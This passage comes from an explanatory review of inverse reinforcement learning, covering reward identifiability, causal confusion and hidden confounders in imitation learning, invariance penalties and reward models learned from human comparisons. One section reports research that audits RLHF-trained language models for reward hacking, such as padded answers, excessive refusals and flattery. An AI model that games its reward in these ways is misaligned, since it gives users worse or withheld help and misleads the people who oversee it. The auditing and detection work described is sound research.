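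A simple version of this method learns the reward that merely encourages copying. Fu and colleagues therefore split the classifier's learned function into two parts:

f(s, s′) = g(s) + [γh(s′) − h(s)].

The first part, g, depends only on the state and is the reward that the agent will take to new environments. The part in brackets is a potential term, which the program discards after training. If the environment is deterministic and the true reward also depends only on the state, then at the optimum g equals the true reward plus a constant, and h equals the value function plus a constant.

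Fu and colleagues also proved more generally that if the true and learned rewards both depend only on the state, a learned reward that makes the right policy optimal in training will do so under any dynamics. This requires the training environment to satisfy a technical condition that lets the learner recover separate terms for the current state and the next state from their sum. Conversely, they proved that a learned reward that works under all dynamics must depend only on the state.

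In a test with 16 states and randomly drawn transition probabilities, the method recovered the true reward. In larger simulations with changed dynamics, its rewards produced optimal or nearly optimal behaviour, while methods that ignored shaping failed. When the dynamics did not change, the method performed about as well as GAIL, an adversarial method that learns only a policy.

The assumption that the demonstrator's reward depends only on the state is sometimes false. For example, a courier may dislike carrying a parcel upstairs because of the effort, which depends on the action. Even the undetermined constant can matter in tasks that end. Adding 1 to the reward for every step would not change the best policy in a task that runs forever, but if the task ends on delivery, it could make it optimal for the delivery robot to delay.

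### Watching the same person in different places

A second environment can provide the missing information directly. If a demonstrator has the same reward in both, the two expressions for it must match in every state and for every action:

log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s′)] = log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s′)].

E₁ and E₂ are averages over the next states in each environment. With 3 states and 2 actions, there are 6 equations and 6 unknown values. At most 5 of the equations can be independent, because adding a constant to the reward changes neither policy. The learner can find the reward up to that constant if the environments differ enough, but a second set of observations from an identical environment adds no information.

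Cao and colleagues proved that sufficiently different dynamics or two different discount factors can be enough. Skalse's detour shows why a second discount factor helps: a demonstrator with γ = 0.9 behaves the same with or without the added 90 and −100, but one with γ = 0.8 and the same reward would take the detour more often if those terms were present. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments and to experts who differ in both dynamics and discounting.

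Demonstrations are hard to collect, so it helps to choose environments where they reveal the most about the reward. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled operator for each demonstration. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner pick the dynamics for each new batch. The learner tries each available environment in turn, then chooses the one where the demonstrator's behaviour depends most on aspects of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

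The loss from using the learned reward in any of the available environments provably falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations. This rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. In other environments, some error may remain however many demonstrations the learner collects. In experiments, the method needed as few as one-fifth as many demonstrations as competing methods to learn an equally transferable reward.

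These guarantees need strong assumptions. The reward must be a weighted sum of known features of states and actions, so reward cannot move between next states the way it can in Skalse and colleagues' theorem. The learner must also know how noisy the demonstrator is. If the demonstrator is less rational than the learner assumes, the guarantee includes an extra error proportional to the shortfall.

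When the learner can observe the demonstrator in only one environment, it needs another way to choose a reward from the feasible set. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) fixes the average reward that a chosen reference policy would earn in each state. One common version sets the reward of one action, such as doing nothing, to zero in every state. This makes the reward unique but not necessarily correct. In a hospital, setting the reward for doing nothing to zero would mean that an hour without treatment is no worse for a critically ill patient than for a healthy one.

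Given such a choice, Hao and colleagues ask how best to estimate behaviour for the new environment. The obvious method learns the reward first and then plans with it, so small errors in the equations for the first environment cause proportional errors in the second. Solving the equations for both environments together cancels this effect to first order, so the remaining effect shrinks faster than the original errors. Both methods still have sampling error. Tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory. The improvement is statistical and doesn't help if the chosen reward is the wrong member of the feasible set.

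### Goals or mistakes

All these methods need a rule that connects rewards to actions. A courier who leaves a parcel behind may have meant to deliver it and forgotten, or may have wanted to leave it there. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines whether a learner could infer both a person's goals and how the person turns them into actions.

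They call the second part a *planner*, a function that takes a reward and produces a policy. It includes all the person's biases and mistakes. Any reward can explain any behaviour with a suitable planner, and several explanations are absurd:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Always produces the observed policy, whatever the reward | 0 everywhere |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
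| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |

Any correct explanation of a person's behavior has a reversed version in which the person wants the opposite and plans in exactly the wrong way. Watching the person in more environments may not help, because the same reversed explanation can fit there too. The results on two environments avoid this problem by assuming the learner already knows how the person plans.

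Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations favours the absurd ones. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. In any valid explanation, running the planner on the reward produces the person's policy, so the explanation can't be much simpler than the policy. Each explanation in the table adds only a few lines of code to the policy, so it is close to the simplest possible. The reversed explanation needs only two extra minus signs, so we can't use simplicity to tell a person's goals from their opposites.

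A reasonable explanation, they argue, needs much more information, because it must specify which actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's Social Security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full explanation would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, and even within one person over time.

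One objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language, so one could invent a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this, but regard such a language as unreasonable because it would have the answer built in. Their claim that reasonable explanations are more complex is also a conjecture, supported by examples and by the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. The argument about reversed goals does not depend on this conjecture.

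Another reply is that many apparent biases may be sensible ways to save mental effort, which would make the planner easier to guess. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that this idea is extremely hard to apply in practice and treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's. They are more hopeful about learning the planner from data, and mention an attempt that starts by assuming noisy rationality and then adjusts the planner to fit a systematically irrational agent. Starting from that assumption makes the attempt unlikely to arrive at the reversed explanation.

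People often agree about what others want and when they are making a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions*, and think that a few of them might let a learner infer the rest from data. By their argument, IRL needs more than behaviour and a preference for simplicity, but it could still work.

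### How wrong the assumed demonstrator can be

In practice, the assumed planner will always be somewhat wrong. Skalse's thesis, which includes results published earlier with Alessandro Abate, analyzes which errors a learner can tolerate. This depends on whether the designer only needs the optimal policies or wants to rank all policies correctly.

| Assumed demonstrator | Learner finds the right optimal policies if the real demonstrator | Learner ranks all policies correctly if the real demonstrator |
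|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Fits the assumption exactly | No general guarantee, even if the assumption is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | Tries every action and takes the best ones most often | Is Boltzmann-rational, with any amount of noise |
| Maximum causal entropy | Meets a condition with no simple description | Is of the same type, with any amount of noise |

The assumption of Boltzmann rationality can be somewhat inaccurate and still work if the designer only wants an optimal policy. For example, it works for a demonstrator who acts optimally 80% of the time and at random otherwise. It fails if people usually make the same mistake, because the learner then infers that the mistake is the best action.

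None of the three standard models is robust to arbitrary errors about the demonstrator's discount factor or beliefs about the dynamics. Suppose a person with a γ of 0.5 takes a reward of 1 now instead of 1.5 at the next step, because the later reward is worth only 0.75 to them. A learner that assumes an optimal demonstrator with a γ of 0.9 would infer that the later reward is at most 1 / 0.9, or about 1.11. An agent that plans with this learned reward and a γ of 0.9 would also take the 1, although with the true reward, waiting is worth 1.35 at that discount factor.

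### Ambiguity and spurious features

A reward is ambiguous when several rewards fit the evidence, and a spurious correlation can lead a learner to choose a bad one. For example, if the lamp above the delivery desk lights up exactly when the robot arrives, a reward for arriving and a reward for the lit lamp fit the same demonstrations, and the learner may choose the reward for the lamp.

Some ambiguity about the reward is harmless in the original environment. For instance, adding a potential-based shaping term to the reward does not change the best policy there. A learner can also adopt a spurious reward when the data and its assumptions leave only one candidate, because the assumptions may be wrong, for example if they overlook a hidden confounder in the demonstrations.

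The remedies also differ. Restricting the reward to states removes potential-based shaping terms, but it cannot separate a reward for the desk from a reward for the lamp, because the robot's position and the light are both part of the state. Demonstrations in a second building would help only if the lamp worked differently there. For example, if it stayed lit in an empty storeroom and the courier still went to the desk, a reward for the lamp alone would no longer fit the demonstrations.

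### Using IRL to audit language models

Recent work applies IRL to language models to find out what their training taught them to pursue. Many developers train these models to score well on a reward model fitted to human comparisons, a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to reconstruct the reward from how training changed the model's behaviour, without access to the original reward model.

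For each prompt, their program takes one answer from the trained model and several from the model before RLHF. A neural network learns to pick out the trained model's answer by scoring each one. If the network learns this perfectly, the score equals the logarithm of the factor by which RLHF changed the answer's probability, plus a number that depends only on the prompt. The program then uses a network called a sparse autoencoder to break the score into contributions from many learned features. To identify the features responsible for reward hacking, it selects those that contribute much more than usual to a small set of answers known to be hacked.

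Beigi and colleagues tested this on three known problems: artificial over-optimisation of a reward, needlessly long answers, and excessive refusals. The reconstructed rewards correlated with the actual ones at 0.89 or higher. Models trained on them were about as good as the original RLHF models, winning 48% to 52% of their comparisons. The features identified hacked answers with over 90% precision, and training against these features reduced hacking while keeping other capabilities within 3% of the original model.

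Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards could explain the same model, but argue that an audit needs only one that explains the change in behaviour and allows useful interventions. This is reasonable for prompts like those in the tests. On unfamiliar prompts, however, the reconstructed reward may differ from the original, and the reported correlation cannot rule this out. The method also compares two models, so it misses any bad behaviour they share equally. If the model flattered users just as much before RLHF, the reconstructed reward would not reward flattery.

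Training also does not determine the number that depends only on the prompt, because that number has no effect when the network compares answers to the same prompt. It can still affect the search for hacking features, which averages contributions across different prompts. If most of the known hacked answers concern medicine, for example, a feature that only detects medical questions might look suspicious.

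Known examples of hacking can contain spurious correlations. If a model hacks its reward by writing overlong answers, and those answers all use bullet points, an auditor may mistake the bullet points for the cause. Removing the suspected feature from the reward and retraining the model gives better evidence than the correlation, because it shows whether the hacking declines. The auditor still needs to measure length directly, since a model no longer rewarded for bullet points could write overlong paragraphs instead.

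## Hidden causes in demonstrations

Records of demonstrations can mislead a program that learns from them, either by omitting things the demonstrators reacted to or by including things they did not react to. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a program that learns to drive by copying a person. Its camera shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking so well that the program learns to brake when the light is on. When the program drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car does not brake for a pedestrian. If the designer covers the dashboard, the program has less information but drives well, because it has to rely on its view of the road.

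### Better predictions, worse driving

Repeating the last action is an easy way to predict the next one. If a driver switches between braking and accelerating in only 2 of every 100 video frames, a program that repeats the previous action is right 98% of the time, but it never starts braking on its own.

To measure the effect, de Haan and colleagues used behaviour cloning to train programs on a car that must climb a hill, a hopping robot and three Atari games. Some programs could see the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small number on the screen. All the programs predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on data not used in training. As the number of demonstrations grew, the scores of programs that couldn't see the previous action approached the expert's, while programs that could see it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the programs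 that saw the previous action played worse than the others, even though they predicted the expert's actions better.

An earlier driving experiment by Wang and colleagues, which de Haan and colleagues cite, shows the same reversal. Two programs learned to drive in a realistic video game, and one also received the car's recent positions.

| Measure | With recent positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out demonstrations | 0.834 | 0.989 |
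| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions needed | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to find which inputs cause the expert's actions. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, so they trained one network on randomly chosen sets to be able to act on any of them. They then either ran the resulting policies and compared their scores, or asked the expert what to do where the policies disagreed most. Asking the expert took far fewer questions than DAgger, a standard method that repeatedly asks the expert about situations the learner gets into. Both versions use information that the demonstrations do not contain.

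### Causal confusion or feedback

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, dispute the causal diagnosis. They point out that the learner in these experiments sees every relevant variable, so there is no hidden confounder. With unlimited data covering every combination of inputs, plain copying would find the right policy. In the dashboard example, the informative frames come at the start of each braking, when the pedestrian is visible and the driver brakes but the light is still off. These frames are rare, so a program can get them wrong and still predict well overall.

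Spencer and colleagues attribute the damage to feedback. The learner's own actions determine what it sees next, so one mistake can take it to situations the expert never visited, where it makes more mistakes. A learner that errs on 1% of steps would average 0.5 mistakes in a 50-step run if errors did not affect later steps. With feedback, the theoretical limit is the error rate times the square of the number of steps, or 25 mistakes. Spencer and colleagues propose to correct this with a simulator, which shows where the learner's policy leads, and prove that this works if the expert visits every situation at least occasionally.

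They also found that plain copying did very well on the simulated robots commonly used to compare imitation methods, so success on those tests is little evidence for or against either diagnosis. They accept that a cause missing from the records would lead to poor performance even with unlimited data.

In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) call this problem "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". They add a small network to a robot's existing policy and train it on a human operator's corrections. Suppose the policy plans to move the gripper 3 mm and the operator moves it 5 mm, so the correction is 2 mm. If the network receives the planned 3 mm as an input, it can learn to predict the operator's 5 mm from the camera images and subtract the 3 mm. Guo and colleagues proved that training it this way is equivalent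 to learning the operator's whole action from scratch. Withholding the planned action from the network avoids this. In a test of plugging a connector into a socket, their system raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3% with two hours of human data.

Guo and colleagues stress that no amount of data removes the shortcut. But with unlimited data, a network that learned the operator's whole action would still act correctly. The shortcut does harm because a small network has to learn a hard task from a few corrections, which is close to what Spencer and colleagues argue.

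All these programs copy actions without inferring a reward. An IRL program can make the dashboard mistake too, since a reward for braking when the light is on fits the same recordings. But many IRL programs train in a simulator, where their own mistakes affect what happens next. This protects them from some feedback problems, but it does not reveal what the demonstrator saw if neither the recordings nor the simulator contains it.

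### The tail light that the drone did not film

Drones that film a motorway from above record the cars' speeds and positions but not their tail lights. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, use this footage as an example of demonstrations with a hidden cause. Bareinboim and colleagues reduce it to three variables:

- U is 1 if the car in front is slowing down, which happens half the time. The driver knows this from its tail light.
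- X is 1 if the driver accelerates. The driver does so exactly when the car in front is not slowing down, so X = not U.
- Y is 1 if the distance between the cars ends up right. This happens when X and U differ, so Y = X xor U.

The intended reward increases with Y. The driver always gets Y = 1, but a learner that cannot see the tail light has to choose X without knowing U:

| Car in front | Y for the driver | Y if the learner always accelerates | Y if it never does |
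|---|---|---|---|
| Not slowing (U = 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Slowing (U = 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Mixing the two actions does not help. A learner that accelerates with probability p averages 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 for any p, including the driver's own frequency of accelerating. No policy that ignores the tail light can therefore match the driver.

Standard IRL does not report this. The footage contains X and Y but not U, and Y is 1 in every record, whether the driver accelerated or not. If the program uses these records to estimate the effect of each action, it calculates an average Y of 1 for every policy. It may then return "always accelerate" as a policy that does as well as the driver, although that policy gets the distance wrong half the time, and more footage would not correct the error.

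The program's error is about what the actions cause. Its learned reward correctly treats a higher Y as better. A program that could test its policy in traffic and measure Y would find the average of 0.5. Confounded potentials in reward shaping are less dangerous because the agent receives the true task reward as it learns.

### When copying is enough

Hidden influences are sometimes harmless. If a driver's mood affects the choice between two lanes but has no other effect on the journey, an imitator can choose between the lanes at random with the same probabilities and get the same distribution of results. The tail light is different because it gives the driver information about something that also affects the outcome.

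The *imitation backdoor condition* separates these cases. For a single action, one takes the causal diagram and deletes every arrow that leaves the action. The imitator must then be able to see a set of variables that blocks every remaining path between the action and the outcome. If it can, copying how often the demonstrator chose each action, given those variables, achieves the demonstrator's results. In the tail-light example, this path remains:

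action ← tail light → outcome

Only the tail light could block the path, and the imitator cannot see the tail light. Adding the cars' recorded speeds and positions does not block the path. If the tail light affected the outcome only through the driver's action, the right-hand arrow would disappear and copying would work.

Zhang and colleagues proved that this condition is sufficient and necessary when the learner knows nothing about the mechanisms beyond the diagram. If no set of visible variables satisfies it, copying fails under some set of mechanisms consistent with the diagram. Copying may still work under the actual mechanisms, and the learner can sometimes use the recorded probabilities to find a policy that works.

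Another exception arises in tasks with several actions, where a wrong early action does no harm if the imitator's later actions remove its influence on the outcome. For instance, a courier may start in the wrong corridor but reach the desk by the same final route.

Bareinboim and colleagues tested the condition on four small diagrams, each with 10,000 randomly generated sets of mechanisms. They compared three ways to choose the imitator's inputs. The table gives the average gap between the demonstrator's result and the imitator's:

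| Diagram | Inputs that meet the condition | Recorded direct causes of the action | Everything recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.13% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 0.20% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.04% | 0.27% | 0.26% |
| 4 | None exist | 0.19% | 0.19% |

Using every recorded variable increased the error in diagram 1, while leaving out a variable that the demonstrator ignored increased it in diagram 2. So an imitator can't safely default to using every recorded variable or only those the demonstrator used. But the average gaps are all tiny. Random mechanisms seldom combine as badly as those in the tail-light example, where the imitator loses half the reward.

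A person has to supply the diagram, and the footage alone cannot confirm it. The drone would record the same values of X and Y on a road where the distance was always right whatever the driver did, and on that road any policy would be fine. If a designer forgot about tail lights and drew a diagram that permits copying, the method would accept it, and the car would still get the distance wrong half the time.

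Other assumptions can sometimes replace the diagram. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, consider a program that learns to set air fares. The airline's experts know about seasons and events that the records omit. Fares also change with operating costs that neither the experts nor the program observes. A program that predicts fares from recent history will treat some of these cost-driven changes as the experts' decisions.

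Their method assumes that the hidden costs add to the experts' choice and that costs more than k steps apart are unrelated. The program then looks for a policy whose errors cannot be predicted from records at least k steps old. Those records carry information about the present situation but none about today's hidden costs, so they serve as an *instrument*, a variable that affects the inputs but is unrelated to the hidden noise. The longer the costs persist, the older the records must be and the less information they carry about the present. The program can estimate what the experts know about seasons and events only as far as the history reflects it, so some gap usually remains.

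### Inferring a reward as a game

Causal IRL extends the backdoor condition to programs that work with rewards. Bareinboim and colleagues describe it as a game between a policy and an opponent. The opponent picks the reward function, from a family that the designer considers possible, that makes the policy look worst beside the demonstrator. The program searches for the policy π that keeps this worst gap as small as possible:

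smallest over π of [ largest over R of ( demonstrator's average R(Y) − average R(Y) under π ) ]

If the result is zero or less, the policy does at least as well as the demonstrator under every reward in the family, including the intended one if the family contains it. The policy can also outperform a demonstrator who makes mistakes. Suppose a driver should always accelerate but does so only 90% of the time, and there is no hidden cause. Copying the driver gives an average Y of 0.9. If the designer knows that the reward increases with Y, solving the game gives the policy "always accelerate", which has an average Y of 1.

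To play this game, the program has to calculate what each policy would achieve. Standard IRL gets this wrong in the tail-light example, where it calculates a gap of 0 when the true gap is half the driver's reward. Causal IRL restricts the policy to inputs that meet the backdoor condition and drops any input that the condition does not need. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the results of every permitted policy can then be calculated from the records and the diagram. An unnecessary input can make those results impossible to calculate, even if copying with that input would be safe. Once the inputs are chosen, existing algorithms such as GAIL can solve the game. In the tail-light example no permitted inputs exist, so causal IRL gives a warning instead of a gap of 0.

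The game is less useful to a designer who wants to know what the demonstrator was pursuing. The opponent picks a reward to expose the policy's weaknesses, so its choice is not an estimate of the intended reward. Several rewards may still fit the behaviour, as they do without confounding, and the guarantee applies only in the environment that the diagram describes.

### Longer tasks

Early causal methods worked only on short tasks with few variables. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) adapted them to simulated robots that walk through mazes for up to 2,000 steps. In one task, the robot is a four-legged "ant" walking in an unrecorded wind. The expert sees which way the ant's body is facing, but the imitator sees only a compass reading that depends on both that direction and the wind.

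The compass is a collider, since it is a common effect of the two. Using it as an input opens this path between the action and the outcome:

action ← direction → compass ← wind → outcome

For example, an imitator may learn that the expert turns right when the compass points east. This pattern holds only while the wind blows as it did in the demonstrations, so the imitator steers into walls after the wind changes.

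Checking the backdoor condition over a thousand steps would take too much computation, so Tagor and colleagues check a short stretch of k + 1 steps and apply the result to the whole run. This assumes that no influence reaches back more than k steps and that the mechanisms stay the same throughout. They then feed the permitted inputs to two existing IRL algorithms, SQIL and IQ-Learn. SQIL gives a reward of 1 for each of the expert's recorded moves and 0 for each of the agent's own. IQ-Learn learns action values that imply a reward consistent with the expert's behaviour.

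The table gives success rates after the wind changed or, for the humanoid robot, after a change in the hidden ground tremors that disturbed its vibration sensor:

| Maze | Expert | Causal cloning | Causal GAIL | Causal SQIL | Causal IQ-Learn | Best method using every input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 87.6% | 77.9% | 74.1% | 90.7% | 84.3% | 0.0% |
| Ant, large | 55.9% | 39.8% | 7.3% | 45.0% | 58.9% | 0.0% |
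| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 10.4% | 0.0% | 24.7% | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 3.0% | 5.0% |

The difference is very large in the ant mazes. In the large humanoid maze, even the expert rarely succeeds, and the results are too close to rank the methods.

During training, when the wind blew as it had for the expert, the methods that used the compass did about as well as the others and sometimes better, so no one could have predicted the later failure from their scores. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a similar dependence in a simulated recommender system. With 100 expert demonstrations, the imitator achieved the best possible score as long as the hidden context kept its original distribution, and its score fell as the distribution moved away from the original. The compass causes harm only when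 the wind changes, whereas the tail light causes harm even if traffic never changes, because the imitator lacks information it needs.

The causal methods succeeded here by ignoring one sensor. Tagor and colleagues knew which one to ignore because they had built the simulation, and they acknowledge that their approach relies on knowing the causal diagram. The imitator also cannot see the body's direction, so it does not meet the full condition for matching the expert. Its good results show that the other sensors carried enough information for these mazes, but the theory does not guarantee this elsewhere.

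### Estimating what the demonstrator saw

Designers can look for signs that the records omit something even when they don't know what is missing. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of doctors who prescribe treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records omit blood pressure, ordinary IRL may assign B the higher reward and treat every prescription of A as a mistake. The records are equally consistent with doctors who always choose correctly, using information that was not recorded.

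Benac and colleagues assume that the demonstrators are nearly optimal, then measure how much hidden context this assumption requires. Their method, which needs no causal diagram, first fits one reward to all the demonstrations. It then freezes that reward and adds a separate adjustment for each demonstration, penalizing larger adjustments, until the recorded actions look close to optimal. The average size of the adjustments measures how much context may be missing.

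They tested it by hiding variables from the program in a cancer simulator and in real records of blood-pressure treatment in intensive care:

| Information available to the program | Actions predicted by ordinary IRL | With adjustments | Size of adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer: all but one variable | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
| Cancer: time and two tissue measurements | 91.7% | 97.2% | 0.91 |
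| Cancer: time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care: everything recorded | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care: time and weak predictors | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
| Intensive care: time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The size of the adjustments is more informative than the better predictions, because large enough adjustments could improve predictions by encoding every action. The adjustments grew when Benac and colleagues hid useful variables and hardly changed when they hid weak predictors. In a simulated navigation task, their size was 2.7 with two hidden yes-or-no facts and 1.1 or 1.2 with only one.

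This measure could flag the tail light, because the driver's choices vary for no recorded reason. It would also flag an erratic driver, since the program cannot distinguish missing information from mistakes or changing tastes. It would miss the dashboard light, which predicts the driver's braking almost perfectly, so the program would need almost no adjustments even though a policy based on that light is dangerous.

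### Demonstrators with different habits

Large collections of demonstrations usually come from several people. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) argues that merging these people's demonstrations can make their habits look like their goal.

Suppose 50 recorded deliveries all reach the desk. In 40 of them, couriers from one depot take the lift, and in the other 10, couriers from another depot take the stairs. Both routes are equally good. Maximum-entropy IRL fits a reward under which the lift has a probability of 0.8. If r is the extra reward for the lift, then e^r / (e^r + 1) = 0.8, so r = log 4, or about 1.39. The learned reward favours the lift only because one depot supplied more recordings. An agent trained on this reward may keep using the lift even if it later becomes slow.

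The *invariance principle* offers a way to find such features. If a feature drives the intended reward, its relation to good performance should be the same for every group of demonstrators. The designer therefore keeps the groups separate and looks for one reward that fits each group's demonstrations. Reaching the desk passes this test, but the lift fails because fitting the first depot's records requires a large positive reward and fitting the second's requires a large negative one.

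Ovinnikov and colleagues build the principle into IRL with a penalty from *invariant risk minimisation*, a method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed for classifiers in 2019. In the simplest version, the penalty for each group is the squared difference between the group's average features and those the learned reward predicts. The penalty on the lift is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 for the first depot and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 for the second. The program also learns the features, so it can remove this penalty by dropping the lift from them. It then predicts the couriers' routes less accurately, so the designer must choose how much weight to give the penalty.

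In a small grid, three groups of demonstrators took different routes from one corner to the opposite one, and one group supplied most of the data. Ordinary IRL learned a reward that overfitted the recorded paths and did not capture the goal. With the penalty, the learned reward reflected all the routes.

For a harder test, Ovinnikov and colleagues learned rewards for five simulated robots and then trained new policies with those rewards after randomly changing the robots' physical properties. These are the average scores, measured by the true reward, after changes to body mass. The rewards come from adversarial IRL, either alone, with a standard smoothness penalty that ignores the groups, or with the invariance penalty:

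| Robot | Expert | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,168 | 581 | 1,194 | 1,880 |
| Walker2D | 3,565 | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 3,120 | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,341 | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,774 | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The invariance penalty also gave the highest average for all five robots with two other IRL algorithms, though results varied widely between runs. It is less clear that it worked by removing habits. For three of the robots in the table, the smoothness penalty achieved most of the same improvement. The demonstrators were also trained policies with random noise added to some of their actions, not people with different habits. Ovinnikov and colleagues selected the best penalty strengths for each robot, from a larger set for the invariance penalty. They name the lack of an automatic way to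 select strengths as the method's main limitation, and a designer who cannot measure the true reward would struggle to make that selection.

The principle also depends on the groups differing in the right ways. If every courier takes the lift, taking the lift passes the test and stays in the reward. If one depot handles fragile parcels gently and the other throws them, gentle handling fails the test, although the customers care about it.

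Studies of classifiers have found further weaknesses in the penalty. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) proves that in a simple linear setting, the method is sure to find the right predictor only if there are more training groups than spurious features. Otherwise, a predictor that uses only spurious features can fit the training data better than the correct one. Three depots would be enough for two spurious features but not for three. In the non-linear case, a predictor can satisfy the penalty almost perfectly and still fail elsewhere, unless the training groups cover nearly every situation the program will encounter.

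*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) adds that the method can fail if the training groups are too alike, and that several predictors may be invariant, in which case the one that does best in training may do badly in a new environment. These theorems concern classifiers, but Ovinnikov and colleagues use the same linear form of the penalty, and adversarial IRL obtains its reward from a classifier. A designer who relies on this method therefore needs many groups of demonstrators who share a goal but differ in the habits that the reward should ignore.

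## Reward models trained on human comparisons

People who cannot perform a task can often tell which of two attempts is better, and a reward model learns from such judgements. Its data usually include failures as well as successes, which demonstrations rarely do, but it can also reward spurious features, as IRL can. Training under the Bradley-Terry model raises the score of features that chosen items contain more of than rejected ones. If a judge prefers delivery runs that reach the desk, and most of those runs use the lift, a reward model can predict the judge's choices well by rewarding lift rides.

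A comparison also gives the learner very little information. If two runs differ in twenty ways, the learner can't tell from the judge's choice which difference mattered.

### Accurate rewards and failing robots

Tien, He and colleagues (2022) describe *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* as the first systematic study of this problem. They used three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to move its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a known true reward, so they could measure how well a learned reward worked.

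A policy trained on the true reward produced 324 runs, taking random actions from 0% to 100% of the time, so the runs ranged from expert to very poor. All 324 × 323 / 2 = 52,326 possible pairs were labeled using the true reward instead of human judgment, so no labels were wrong. A neural network learned a reward from these comparisons, and a new policy trained on that reward for a million steps. The accuracy figures come from 1,770 comparisons between 60 other runs.

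| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward gave the failing policy a higher total than it gave the policy trained on the true reward, so the policies did not fail for lack of training. In Feeding, for example, the totals were 277 and 124.

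The Reacher arm folded itself up and spun. In the training runs, joint speed had a slight positive correlation with reward, so the network gave speed a small positive weight. The arm spun much faster than in any training run, so this small weight produced a large reward. Yet the network had correctly learned that folding up without spinning was worse than reaching the target.

The feeding robot's mistake concerned distance. Suppose we measure the spoon's position along a line through the mouth, with negative numbers in front of the face and positive numbers behind it. The true reward falls with the absolute distance from the mouth. In most training runs the spoon approached from the front, where moving closer to the mouth also means moving towards higher numbers. A reward that simply rises with the position fits those runs equally well:

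| Spoon's position | Minus the absolute distance | Signed position |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | −20 | −20 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind the mouth | −20 | +20 |

The network learned something close to the right-hand column, and the robot moved the spoon towards the head and even behind it. The scratching robot made a similar mistake. Its learned reward also gave too much weight to the commands for two joints, so the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

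The spoon's position affects the intended reward, so it is not a spurious feature. The network had the right input but learned the wrong relation between that input and the reward. Removing every irrelevant input would not have prevented this error.

### What made the learned rewards worse

Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 5.7% to 60.3% in Feeding, but only from 4.0% to 10.0% in Reacher and from 0% to 1.3% in Itch Scratching. The larger sets only added more runs of the same kind. Results were better for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward depends almost entirely on its forward speed. The network received that speed as an input, and with 7,140 comparisons or more it learned a reward roughly consistent with the true one.

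Tien and colleagues then varied the inputs and the labels. In Reacher, joint angles and speeds do not affect the true reward. Removing these distractors from the reward model's inputs greatly improved the policy, and adding more of them made it worse. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, where the main error concerned the spoon's position.

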